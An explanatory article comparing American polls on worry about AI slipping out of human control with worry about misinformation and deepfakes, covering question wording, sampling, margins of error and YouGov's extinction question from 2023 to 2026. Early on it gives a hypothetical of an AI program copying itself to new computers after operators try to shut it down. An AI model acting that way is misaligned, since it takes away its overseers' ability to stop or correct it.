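# Public worry about losing control of AI, compared with worry about misinformation and deepfakes

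## What polls ask about AI, and what "worry" measures

Researchers have surveyed the public about artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2014. Two groups of worries recur in their questions. One is that AI systems will slip out of human control, perhaps to the point of ending humanity. The other is that AI will spread falsehoods, faked recordings and machine-made text that passes for a person's. Which group worries people more depends a good deal on whom pollsters ask and how they word the question. Most of the evidence is American or British, and it does not generalize well to other countries. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) noted that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than Americans or Britons.

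### The kinds of worry

Loss of control means that AI systems act in ways that people did not intend and cannot stop or correct. For example, a program that carries out tasks by itself might keep copying itself to new computers after its operators have tried to shut it down, which would be loss of control even if nobody were harmed. Whether AI could end the human race is a narrower question. A person can worry about either one without the other, though commentators often treat answers about extinction as a measure of worry about loss of control. Someone may expect runaway systems to cause expensive trouble but not extinction, or may imagine AI helping to kill everyone while following its orders exactly, for example by designing a virus for a terrorist group.

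The virus, like fraud and hacking, falls under a different worry, that people will use AI to do harm. In these cases the system does what its user wants, and the harm comes from the user's intent.

The worries about deception overlap a good deal. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone meant to deceive, so a chatbot that gives the wrong date for an election produces misinformation. A deepfake is a realistic image, sound or video that someone has made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. Undisclosed AI content is anything made by AI that somebody presents without saying so. A chatbot's restaurant review may be accurate, but readers may still feel cheated when they learn where it came from. A faked recording of a candidate taking a bribe fits nearly all of these descriptions, so adding up the shares of people who worry about each item would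 count the same worry several times.

The word "control" is also hard to interpret in polls, because it has several everyday meanings. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports on a June 2026 poll of 1,002 registered American voters, in which 79% felt that they control technology and 20% that technology controls them, about the same as nearly 30 years earlier. These answers presumably concern people's own lives, such as whether they can put the phone down or feel at the mercy of their devices. A voter can feel in charge of her phone and still expect a laboratory to lose control of an AI system, so the answers don't show whether voters think AI will stay under human control. They have stayed steady through three decades of new technology, which suggests that they mostly reflect how people see themselves.

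Control can also mean political power. In the same poll, 52% called big tech the greater threat to the country's future and 47% chose big government, compared with 35% and 58% in 2019. People who want AI "under control" in this sense want its makers to be accountable, and may have no view about AI systems disobeying people.

### Three ways of asking, and ten invented people

With a rating question, pollsters ask how worried people are about each item separately, so every item can score high. When Fox News (2026) asked registered voters to rate a list of issues in March, 66% were extremely or very concerned about AI, compared with 86% about inflation, 81% about healthcare and 80% about gas prices. A forced-choice question makes people pick one or a few items from a list. Puck's *April 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), a poll of 1,012 American voters for a news outlet, begins its question about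 national issues with "If you had to choose just one" and offers sixteen options in random order. With an open-ended question, respondents answer in their own words, and researchers sort the answers into categories afterwards.

The form of a poll question alone can change how worries rank. Suppose a pollster asks ten people about three worries, one at a time. Nine are very worried about misinformation, six about job losses and five about loss of control. But those last five fear loss of control most, and it comes first when each person may pick only one worry. When the pollster asks the same ten to name the dangers of AI that come to mind, without giving them a list, five mention jobs, perhaps because a colleague has just lost one. Only one mentions loss of control, and one can think of nothing.

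| How the pollster asks | Misinformation | Job losses | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating: "very worried" | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Forced choice: biggest worry | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Open-ended: first thing mentioned | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Each worry comes first once, and nobody has changed their mind. Ratings measure how widely people share a worry, while forced choices measure which worry wins when they compete. Open-ended answers come closest to salience, which is how readily an issue comes to mind and how much it counts beside other issues. (This is also part of the reason why AI can worry most voters and still rank low among political priorities.)

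Smaller decisions in a poll's design also affect its results. If a pollster splits "misinformation" into "false news" and "deepfakes", people who must choose one worry from a list will divide their votes between the two, whereas people rating each worry separately can rate both highly. Results from ratings also depend on which answers are counted as worry. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), an American survey from February and March, each respondent rated their concern about technology's effects on 15 of 25 things. Half were very concerned about government surveillance, compared with 41% for national security. When the "somewhat concerned" are included, national security is slightly ahead, by 77% to 76%.

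The results of open-ended questions depend on how the answers are sorted. When voters in Fox News's June poll described their feelings about AI, 10% of the answers were categorized as "afraid" or "dangerous", 3% as potential abuse and 1% as fears of science fiction. Somebody who says "it scares me" may be thinking of deepfakes or of rogue machines, and the "afraid" or "dangerous" category doesn't separate the two.

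### How likely, or how bad?

In the same survey, YouGov asked how concerned people were about "the possibility that a technology will cause the end of the human race". Of the respondents, 14% were very concerned and 26% somewhat concerned. YouGov has asked almost the same question about AI since 2023. The wording mixes two judgements, how likely the outcome seems and how bad it would be, so a more concerned respondent does not necessarily think the outcome is more likely. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand might answer "very concerned" because everyone's life is at stake, while someone who puts it at one in five might answer "not very concerned" because he sees no point in worrying about what he cannot change.

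Some respondents probably take the question to mean "would this be terrible?" Most people would consider human extinction terrible, so that reading should raise the total, but it is impossible to tell from the total by how much. It is also impossible to tell from a rise over time whether more people now think extinction is likely or whether people who had already thought about it now take it more seriously.

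The mixture of likelihood and severity in these answers matters most in comparisons. Misinformation topped YouGov's list, with 63% very concerned. Almost everyone believes they have already seen misinformation, so their answers mostly reflect how much harm they think it does, not how likely they think it is. Setting 63% beside 14% therefore compares a present nuisance with an event that has never happened. The gap accurately describes people's answers, but they might not rank the two outcomes that way if both were certain.

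Pollsters can ask about these judgements separately. YouGov also asked how likely it is that a technology will eventually become more intelligent than people, and 19% answered that one already is, 24% thought it very likely and 22% somewhat likely. Those answers don't show whether respondents minded the prospect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on two surveys of American adults, includes a question about expected effects over ten years, and 51% expected AI to harm the accuracy of news and information online. That is a belief about the direction of the effect, which someone can hold without being worried. Dreksler and colleagues found that 88% of the questions in a database of public opinion studies on AI are about what people think or believe and only 4% are about what they feel, though "worry" doesn't fit neatly into either category.

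### Who answers

Most AI polls now reach people online, using one of two kinds of sample. For a probability panel, the pollster recruits people at random from the population, in the United States usually by sending letters to randomly chosen home addresses. An opt-in panel is made up of volunteers, who may have come from an advertisement or a website that pays for answers. The pollster then weights the volunteers' answers, counting some more heavily than others, so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age and education.

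Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* checks both kinds of sample against 28 official figures on matters such as voting, health and work. In 2021 Pew, an American polling organisation, put the same questions to three opt-in samples and three probability-based panels, almost 30,000 people in all. The probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8, rising to 11.2 among adults under 30. No official figure exists for worry about AI, so nobody can check polls about it in the same way.

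Some polling error comes from people who click through surveys for the reward. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes an opt-in survey of 11,114 Americans in which 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station. On one open-ended question, 12% of the answers were gibberish, irrelevant or probably written by AI. Inattentive people also tend to pick options near the top of a list. This would inflate worry on a scale that begins with "very concerned". On a forced-choice list in random order, it would spread their answers across the items and raise the share of those that are rarely chosen.

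Opt-in polls can still be useful. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* of May 2026, Courtney Kennedy, who heads its work on methods, accepted that opt-in and probability-based polls may give similar results for the opinion of all adults on a given topic. An opt-in figure for the whole public therefore deserves more trust than the same poll's figure for young people. Probability panels also have weaknesses. For Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 87% of the panel members whom Pew approached took part, but the response rate is 3% after accounting for everyone who refused to join the panel or dropped out earlier.

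### Margins of error, and how to compare two polls

The margin of error is the range around a poll figure within which chance in sampling would usually keep the true value. "Usually" means 95 times in 100. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, the margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The margin of error is widest when *p* is one half, and pollsters normally report the margin for that case. A sample of about 1,100 people has a margin of 3 points, and a subgroup of 160 has a margin of 8. Weighting widens the margin. For the 1,320 respondents in Annenberg's summer survey, the formula gives 2.7 points, but the centre reports 3.5 after allowing for the weights.

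To judge whether opinion has moved between two polls, one needs the margin on the difference, and that is larger than the margin on either poll. Franklin (2002), in *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls*, sets out the rule. Chance errors in two independent samples sometimes add up and sometimes cancel out, so the margins do not simply add; their squares do. The margin on the difference is

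√(*m*₁² + *m*₂²)

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the margins of the two polls. For two polls with margins of 3 points, it comes to 4.2. Pew's AI survey of February 2026 had a margin of 1.6 points, and its June survey, which Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes, had one of 1.8. The squares sum to 5.8, whose root is 2.4. If the share of worried Americans rose by 2 points between those surveys, chance could account for it.

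Between Annenberg's two surveys of 2026, about four months apart, one answer changed by more than sampling error would be likely to explain, and another did not. Opposition to new data centers in the respondent's area rose by 11.8 points, with a range of 6.9 to 16.6 points for the true change. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country fell by 2.4 points, but the range runs from a 7.2-point fall to a 2.4-point rise, so it may not have fallen at all. The rule for judging changes is too cautious here because most respondents took part both times, which reduces sampling error. Surveying the same people also shows how much individual answers can shift while the total barely changes. The correlation between a person's earlier and later answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everybody had kept their place relative to everyone else.

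Comparing two options within one forced-choice question requires a different formula, because respondents who choose one option cannot choose the other. Franklin gives the margin of error for the gap between shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ as 1.96 × √((*p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²)/(*n* − 1)). The margin is small when both shares are small. If 6% of 1,000 people choose one option and 3% choose the other, the gap is 3 points, with a margin of error of 1.9 points.

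These calculations cover only chance variation in who gets sampled, not bad wording, dishonest answers or people the pollster never reached. They have no proper basis for opt-in panels, because the sample isn't random. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) quotes the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, which calls a sampling margin for such a poll "misleading". YouGov still publishes one (2.8 points for its technology survey), and it is best to treat it as a minimum. Several polls moving in the same direction are better evidence of a change than any two, as Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* advised in 2016.

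### Why long series are rare

A trend can be confirmed across several polls only if each has repeated the same question over time, and few have. Dreksler and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that they knew of no survey tracking American attitudes to AI over time, and that such efforts rarely have reliable long-term funding. Germany had a monthly survey of a thousand people between 2020 and 2024. British government departments began trackers in 2019 and 2021 that each ran for a few years. Many other studies were single snapshots, and some asked about "robots", "algorithms" or "automation" rather than AI. Quality also varied. Of the 112 studies whose sampling method the reviewers could classify, only 18% used probability samples.

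Two YouGov series, with new results twice a year, partly filled the American gap. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* draws on both. One goes back to January 2021 and covers the automation of people's own work, while the other covers whether robots will surpass human intelligence. Neither covers loss of control or deception.

The meaning of a survey question may change over time even if its wording doesn't. Some people used to associate AI with robots, and Dreksler and colleagues expected that to change as people encountered tools like ChatGPT. By the summer of 2026, about four in five American adults in Annenberg's survey had used AI within the past month. People who say they are worried now may therefore be thinking of a product they know well, while people who gave the same answer a few years ago could have been thinking of a film.

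## Surveys that put several AI worries side by side

Worries about deception and loss of control are easiest to compare when the same people rate both at about the same time. Otherwise, a gap between two polls could come from differences in their samples, dates or wording. In the American surveys that do this, respondents worry much more about misinformation than about AI dominating or ending humanity. But the gap narrows, and in one case disappears, when pollsters ask about control without suggesting that AI will take over or kill anyone.

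### Rating many worries at once

In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, asked 403 Americans to rate 16 concerns about AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Each person saw the concerns one at a time, in random order. The participants were volunteers from the website's own recruitment platform. Travis M. reports in *Study Report* that about three quarters of them claimed at least moderate knowledge of AI, so they may have been better informed than most Americans, or at least more confident.

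Misinformation, which the study defined to include deepfakes, came first. Scams and manipulation came second, authoritarian control third and job losses fourth. "Ceding of more and more control to AIs" came seventh. It was defined as AI running more and more of society while people decide less. That is not quite loss of control, since people might hand over decisions willingly and still be able to take them back. Superintelligence, described to participants as an AI that far surpasses people and gains the power to shape civilization, potentially in harmful ways, came 13th. Only a longer description, shown to about half of participants, mentioned extinction, warning that such a system "going off the rails" could end all life on earth. Superintelligence still averaged above 2, or "somewhat concerned", as did every other item except the possibility that AI systems themselves suffer.

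The order is firm at the top and loose in the middle. The study gives each average a 95% confidence interval, which works like a margin of error, and shows it as a bar on a chart. The intervals for the top three concerns don't overlap with those of anything below fourth place, so misinformation did score higher than both ceding control and superintelligence. Below the top few, the averages lie close together, and the six places between ceding control and superintelligence may mean little. With 403 people, each interval probably reaches about 0.12 points either side of the average. (This assumes a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread, of 1.2, which would be ordinary for a five-point scale.)

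Looking for overlap is a stricter test than necessary, because the same people rated every concern. Those who rated one concern highly tended to rate the others highly too, with an average correlation of 0.48. The margin on the difference between two averages is then

1.96 × *s* × √(2(1 − *r*)/*n*)

where *s* is the standard deviation, *r* the correlation and *n* the number of people. Here it comes to about 0.12 points, whereas two intervals of this width stop overlapping only when the averages are 0.23 apart. Some differences in the middle of the list could therefore be real even where the bars overlap.

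One general tendency to worry about AI accounted for about half of the variation in all 16 ratings, so the public doesn't divide neatly into people who fear deepfakes and people who fear losing control of AI. People with these two fears also don't differ much in other ways. Concern about superintelligence was slightly higher among people who called themselves spiritual (a correlation of 0.20), while concern about misinformation had no notable link with any trait in the study, including age, education and politics.

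The worries about deception ranked far apart. Misinformation and scams scored high, but secret use of AI, for instance to write a school assignment, came 12th, next to superintelligence in the ranking, and low-quality AI content came 14th.

A much larger survey put misinformation third. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, commissioned YouGov to question 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents saw 20 possible harms, flagged those that concerned them personally and rated how worried they were. Job losses worried 64% of respondents, becoming unable to think without AI worried 56% and misinformation worried 52%. Respondents mentioned AI "going rogue" less often than criminal use, surveillance or terrorism. The share worried about it must be between a quarter and a half, since only three harms worried a majority and none worried fewer than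 a quarter. Asking people to flag harms first probably lowers all the figures, because they can pass over a harm without considering how worried they are. Anthropic also has an interest in what the public fears about its products, though nothing in the ranking looks especially convenient for the company.

The widest gap is in YouGov's technology survey of 2,177 adult citizens, conducted from February 18 to March 1, 2026. In that survey, 84% were very or somewhat concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned about the possibility that a technology will end the human race. Another 45% were not very or not at all concerned about that possibility. The results were similar among people who had worked in the technology industry, at 86% and 43%.

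YouGov asked these questions about technology, not AI. People worried about misinformation may have been thinking of social media, which 53% of respondents believed had harmed society, compared with 43% for AI. Those worried about the end of the human race may have been thinking of nuclear weapons. The 43-point gap may therefore overstate or understate how much more people fear AI misinformation than AI extinction. Misinformation was also one item in a long list, where privacy scored 83% and children's development 79%, while the end of the human race had its own question.

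### Leaving extinction out of the question

Some of the gap could come from the wording. "Misinformation in AI output" is a mild phrase that covers everything from a wrong date to a propaganda campaign, whereas "the end of the human race" covers only the worst outcome. Questions about control that don't mention extinction help test this, and the American polling company Verasight has asked one.

Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (May 2026) reports a survey of 1,519 American adults conducted on September 3–8, 2025. Of these, 86% were at least somewhat concerned about misinformation in AI output, 82% about AI taking jobs and 81% about bias. Five weeks earlier, Verasight had asked 1,509 adults about other concerns on the same scale. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that 85% of them were at least somewhat concerned about "loss of human oversight in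 AI use". The surveys' margins of error were 3.1 and 3.3 points, so the one-point difference from misinformation is within the margin of error for the difference, about 4.5 points.

Verasight's earlier survey also asked about "AI dominating humans". Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports that 69% of respondents were concerned about this, 16 points lower than for loss of oversight among the same respondents and on the same scale. Neither item mentions extinction, but "dominating" suggests machines ruling over people. A quarter of respondents were not at all concerned about it, compared with a tenth for loss of oversight.

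The total for oversight may overstate concern, because Verasight's scale has three levels of concern ("extremely", "very" and "somewhat") but only one answer for people without any, "not at all concerned". People with faint doubts have to choose between "somewhat" and "not at all", and many probably choose "somewhat". That may be why three quite different items scored almost the same. Verasight's *Americans are concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks* covers the third item, where the total was also 85%. The scale cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the share who were very or extremely concerned was also the same for all three items, at 58%. For AI dominating humans, it was 41%.

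It is harder to tell what people understand by "oversight." A bank that lets software reject loan applications without any employee reviewing them has lost human oversight, but the software is doing what the bank wants. Some respondents were surely thinking of cases like that, so the 85% includes worry about careless companies as well as systems that nobody can stop.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 13–18, 2025 has the best sample for this comparison, with 4,446 adults reached through a probability panel and a margin of error of 1.5 points. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 67% expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people will ultimately be unable to control. Government Technology's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?* reports that, in the same poll, 77% were worried about "political chaos caused by U.S. rivals"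 and 58% feared that AI could put the future of humankind at risk. Only 14% disagreed that AI would have uncontrollable consequences, and 20% disagreed that it could put humankind at risk.

The political chaos item is an imperfect measure of worry about deception because it also mentions foreign rivals, who worry many Americans quite apart from AI. Fake videos were in the news, though, and BusinessWorld's report on the poll recalled that President Trump had posted an AI-generated video the month before showing an arrest of Barack Obama that never happened. The control item is also ambiguous, since "consequences" could include mass unemployment as well as machines that disobey people.

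| Survey | Deception | Control, without takeover or extinction | Takeover or threat to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–September 2025 | 86%: misinformation in AI output | 85%: loss of human oversight | 69%: AI dominating humans |
| Ipsos, August 2025 | 77%: political chaos caused by rivals | 67%: consequences people cannot control | 58%: risk to the future of humankind |
| Travis M., October 2025 | 1st of 16: misinformation | 7th: ceding control | 13th: superintelligence |
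| YouGov, February–March 2026 | 84%: technology and misinformation | – | 41%: a technology ending the human race |

In the first three surveys, more people worry about the milder control item than about the more extreme one. The difference between the two control items accounts for nearly all of the gap between misinformation and domination in Verasight's data, and for about half of the corresponding gap in the Reuters/Ipsos poll (9 of 19 points). Questions about extinction and other extreme outcomes therefore understate how many people worry about control in a broader sense. But in two of the three surveys, deception still worries more people than the milder control item does, so extreme wording doesn't explain the whole gap.

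### When worries have to compete

Pollsters have rarely asked people to choose from a list of worries that includes both misinformation and loss of control, which would be the natural check on these ratings. (Quinnipiac has asked people to choose between human misuse of AI and autonomous agents, but that question is best discussed with the incidents of 2026.) The closest substitute is an open-ended question that Civiqs, an American online pollster, asked its panel between April and August 2025: "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?"

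Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) sorts 4,565 written answers, weighted to match registered voters, into eleven categories. Software helped with the sorting, and staff reviewed the results. Each respondent counts only once, under the concern they expressed most strongly. This resembles a forced-choice question, except that the people sorting the answers, rather than the respondents, decided which concern was strongest.

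| Main concern about safety | Share |
|---|---|
| Misinformation, mistakes and false output | 21% |
| Malicious use by bad actors | 14% |
| Lack of control and regulation | 12% |
| Dependence and loss of critical thinking | 11% |
| Job losses and social or economic impact | 9% |
| Deepfakes, impersonation and identity fraud | 8% |
| AI becoming autonomous, "Terminator" scenarios | 8% |
| Privacy and data security | 7% |
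| Bias | 7% |
| Environmental impact | 2% |
| Education and cheating | 1% |

Misinformation comes first here too, but much of that category consists of complaints about a faulty product rather than worries about deliberate deception. Many people said that chatbots make things up and present them with confidence, or that AI had given them wrong information. Worries about fraudsters and propagandists mostly fall under malicious use and deepfakes.

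The category "lack of control and regulation" is just as easy to misread. Its answers are mainly about companies that put profit before safety and governments that don't supervise them, and one respondent wondered who was monitoring the people who write the code. Fears that humans will lose control of AI itself are in the "autonomous" category, where many answers refer to the film *Terminator* or to Skynet, its murderous computer network.

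The size of the gap therefore depends on which categories are compared. Under the narrowest definitions, deepfakes and autonomous AI tie at 8%, with a chance error of a little over a point, so neither is far ahead of the other. Misinformation and deepfakes together make up 29%, against 20% for autonomous AI and lack of control together. Adding malicious use would raise the figure for deception further, but some people in that category were thinking of hackers and thieves rather than fakes. The broader definitions give the same order as the ratings.

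The tie also suggests how much listing a worry can raise the share of people who choose it. In a poll of Californians for the campaign group TechEquity, as Futurism reported, deepfakes were the top concern at 64%, followed by disinformation at 59%. When Civiqs asked people to write down what was unsafe about AI, deepfakes were the main concern of only 8%. The samples differ, and Civiqs recorded just one concern per person, which lowers every share. Still, the gap is so large that many people must worry about deepfakes when they are mentioned but not think of them first. The same is presumably true of rogue AI.

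How strongly people worry can also help us guess the result of a forced choice. If few people worry about AI taking over but those who do are terrified, the gap with misinformation should narrow, or even reverse, among the most intense answers. In Verasight's data, the gap narrows in percentage points but widens in proportion. For every 100 people at least somewhat concerned about misinformation, there were about 81 at least somewhat concerned about AI dominating humans. For every 100 *extremely* concerned about misinformation, there were only about 65 extremely concerned about domination.

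So Verasight's figures show no sign of a large, frightened minority that a forced choice would reveal, but they can't rule one out. People who are extremely concerned about both misinformation and the end of humanity would have to pick one, and some would surely pick the end of humanity. The result of a forced choice is even harder to guess for loss of oversight, because extreme concern about it is about as common as extreme concern about misinformation.

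### Why misinformation comes out ahead

People may worry more about deception than about an AI catastrophe because they see deception doing serious damage now and don't expect the catastrophe at all. In that case, the catastrophe scores lower because it seems unlikely. People probably don't consider it less bad, since almost nobody thinks a world full of fake videos would be worse than a world without people.

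There is some direct evidence that likelihood matters. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 American participants scenarios in which a fictional chatbot goes wrong. Participants widely recognized failures visible in a chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but often missed less visible ones, such as problems with how its developers had collected data. Li and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Tolsdorf and colleagues of how people perceive chatbot risks. People thought most of the risks were unlikely, except misinformation and unhelpful answers. Answers about concern mix likelihood with severity, which gives misinformation a big advantage over risks that nobody has yet seen.

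Familiarity alone doesn't produce worry. Low-quality AI content and secret use of AI are among the most familiar AI problems, but Clearer Thinking's participants ranked them 14th and 12th. Autonomous weapons, which hardly any of them can have encountered, came sixth. People also worry about things that haven't happened to them. In Anthropic's survey, 56% were worried that AI would leave people unable to think for themselves, but only about a fifth of those would have felt much disruption if AI had become unavailable the next day, compared with about a third of people without that worry. In Clearer Thinking's survey, 43% were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, while only 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives. People seem to worry only about harms they consider both serious and likely to happen to somebody, though not necessarily to themselves.

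The comparisons above suggest that extreme wording lowers scores, but it isn't clear why. Some people may dismiss "AI dominating humans" just because it sounds like science fiction. People could also reasonably be less concerned about it than about "loss of human oversight" because it is a more drastic and less likely event. If so, the answers again reflect likelihood, and the wording itself has no special effect.

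In Clearer Thinking's study, the 203 participants who read long descriptions of the concerns, with examples, were on average only 0.14 points more concerned than the 200 who read one-sentence definitions, a difference that was not statistically significant. Travis M. concluded that more detail about a danger doesn't reliably increase concern. Because the study was small, the true effect could be as large as about 0.3 points, assuming the same spread of answers as before. The comparison also averages all 16 concerns, so it can't show how the sentence about the end of life on earth affected ratings of superintelligence. But it counts against the idea that frightening language is the main influence on ratings, whether by raising or lowering them. The event a question describes probably matters more than how vividly it is described.

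How likely people think each outcome is therefore seems the best explanation for most of the gap. Wording seems to matter mainly because extreme questions describe events that people don't expect. This is an inference, since none of these surveys asked the same people separately how likely each outcome was and how bad it would be. If it is correct, worry about loss of control should rise when people come to believe that it is happening, even if they think the outcome is no worse than before.

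## YouGov's question on AI and human extinction, 2023 to 2026

Since April 2023, YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. Checking whether worry about losing control rises and falls with people's expectations requires a question that stays much the same for years, and this is the closest one in the United States, though it covers only the worst outcome. In April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The share fell as low as 36% before returning to 45% three years after the first survey. Although the overall share ended close to where it began, there were some large shifts among groups, with older people and liberals becoming more concerned and young people less.

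### April 2023

In late March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter asking researchers to pause the development of certain large AI systems for at least six months, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". On April 3, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. Of the respondents, 19% were very concerned, 27% were somewhat concerned, 40% were not very or not at all concerned, and 13% weren't sure.

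YouGov asked the extinction question last of three, and the first two may have alarmed respondents. It first asked how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence, and then whether respondents supported the pause, quoting the letter's phrase about profound risks. After comments on social media and in the press, YouGov redesigned the poll and ran it again on April 7–11 with 1,000 adult citizens.

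In the new version, respondents first said how likely humanity was to end from any cause within the next 10, 100, 1,000 or one million years, and how much this concerned them. They then considered nine possible causes, including AI. They judged how likely AI was to end the human race and then said how concerned they were, except for the 10% who thought it impossible, who skipped the question about concern. Respondents were asked about the pause only after these questions.

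The total was again 46%, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. Conjointly, another survey company, got similar results with the same question, so the first figure was not just a product of the questions around it. But YouGov changed several things at once, and their effects could have cancelled out. Dropping the letter's warning may have lowered concern, while asking a series of questions about the end of humanity may have raised it.

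AI ranked fifth of the nine causes, with 46% of respondents at least somewhat concerned about it. Two thirds were concerned about nuclear weapons, and as many about world war, compared with 53% for a pandemic and 52% for climate change. An act of God (42%) and an asteroid (37%) came just below AI. Concern often went with perceived likelihood, as the surveys in the previous section would suggest. The share who thought AI at least somewhat likely to end humanity was 44%, close to the share concerned about it. Acts of God were an exception. 62% thought one likely to end humanity but only 42% were concerned, presumably because some believers expect such an end without dreading it.

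In the redesigned poll, only 43% of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race in general, while 46% were concerned about AI ending it and 66% about nuclear weapons. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. It may not be a strict error, since concern isn't quite the same as likelihood. Still, people seem to become more concerned when a pollster names a cause, so the 46% is better read as a reaction to a prompt than as the share of Americans who were already thinking about AI and extinction.

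Support for the pause was more widespread than concern about extinction. In the April 3 poll, 69% supported a six-month pause and 13% opposed it. In the redesigned poll, YouGov randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question. Support was 57% without any arguments, 61% with the letter's warning, and 60% with the warning followed by critics' objections. YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect, but with about 330 people per version, even a 7-point difference could have been due to chance. Many people who supported a pause weren't concerned about extinction. They may have wanted one for other reasons or seen little harm in waiting.

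### How much of this is worry?

Later that month, the research organization Rethink Priorities (2023) tried to find out how much active worry YouGov's result reflected. It recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analyzed answers from 2,444 American adults who had passed the survey's attention checks. It then used a statistical model to estimate the opinions of different types of people, and weighted each type by its share of the population.

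Because "concerned" can mix perceived likelihood, perceived severity and anxiety, the survey had separate questions about worry and likelihood. Respondents said how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and society. An estimated 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all, 21% a fair amount, and fewer than 10% a lot or more.

That question covered every kind of harm from AI, yet only 28% reported at least a fair amount of worry. In YouGov's poll, 46% were concerned about extinction, which is just one of those harms. Many of that 46% can't have been thinking about extinction often, so "concerned" must often mean something like "I would take that seriously if you asked me".

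The answers on likelihood depended heavily on the time frame. Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of adults thought AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. YouGov's question set no deadline, so some of the 44% may have been thinking of the distant future. The answer scales also differed. Someone who answered "somewhat likely" to YouGov might have answered "slightly likely" to Rethink Priorities, which didn't count that answer in its figures.

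When people had to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, only 4% picked AI, the lowest share for any named cause. The next lowest was a pandemic at 8%, while 42% picked nuclear war. Allowing only one answer left out people's second and third fears. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) let 1,128 adult citizens choose up to three causes, and 16% included "robots / artificial intelligence" while 55% included nuclear war. The rise from 4% to 16% doesn't show a trend, because people could pick three causes instead of one.

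Rethink Priorities also considered whether people might hide their fears to avoid looking foolish. Since people may be more candid about others than about themselves, it asked respondents to guess how many Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. The median guess was 13%, slightly above the 9% who expressed that view. The gap could mean that some people hid their fears, or that respondents overestimated how worried others were.

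Everyday worry was more closely linked to expecting AI to be harmful overall than to expecting it to cause extinction. Even people who thought AI might end humanity presumably found it easier to imagine losing a job than to imagine extinction.

### The readings from 2023 to 2026

YouGov has continued to ask about extinction, but not always of the same population or in the same kind of survey.

| Dates | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned | Setting or wording |
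|---|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% | After questions on superhuman AI and the pause |
| April 7–11, 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% | AI among nine threats, likelihood first |
| November 20, 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% | Same wording as on April 3 |
| November 27 – December 3, 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% | Part of a broader AI survey |
| March 5–7, 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 37% | Part of a broader AI survey |
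| June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% | Part of a broader AI survey |
| February 18 – March 1, 2026 | 2,177 adult citizens | 41% | "A technology" instead of AI |
| March 31 – April 2, 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% | Part of a broader AI survey |

YouGov (2023) published the November 2023 reading, and Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the one from late 2024. The March 2025 sample comes from YouGov (2025). The early 2026 reading doesn't belong in the trend because it isn't specifically about AI.

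YouGov (2026) reports a margin of error of 3.8 points for its spring 2026 survey, nearly 30% wider than the simple formula would give, because of weighting. If weighting widened the 2023 margins by the same proportion, the margin of error on the difference between the April 3 and November 2023 polls is about 3 points. The fall from 46% to 43% is right at that limit, so it could be a real change or chance.

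The next fall was larger: the figure dropped by 7 points between November 2023 and late 2024, with a margin of error of 4.7. The recovery between March and June 2025 is less certain. The figure rose by 6 points, but both surveys had a margin of about 4 points, so the margin on their difference is √(4² + 4²), or 5.7. The rise exceeds that margin by so little that rounding could account for the excess.

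Pooling the surveys gives a firmer answer. The two low readings, from late 2024 and March 2025, average 36.5%, and the two after them average 44%, a gap of 7.5 points with a margin of error of about 3.8. This comparison slightly overstates the evidence for a rise, because the readings were grouped after the results were known. Still, concern almost certainly recovered, though not above its starting level. The change from June 2025 to April 2026 was only 2 points.

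The share of people who were very concerned varied less than the total share who were concerned. It was 19% in April 2023, 18% that November, 16% in June 2025 and 18% in April 2026. The share who weren't sure rose from 11% in November 2023 to 18% in April 2026, which lowered the total share concerned that month. Among people who gave an opinion, concern was about the same in April 2026 (54%) as on April 3, 2023 (53%), though it was 48% in November 2023.

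### Deepfakes in the same surveys

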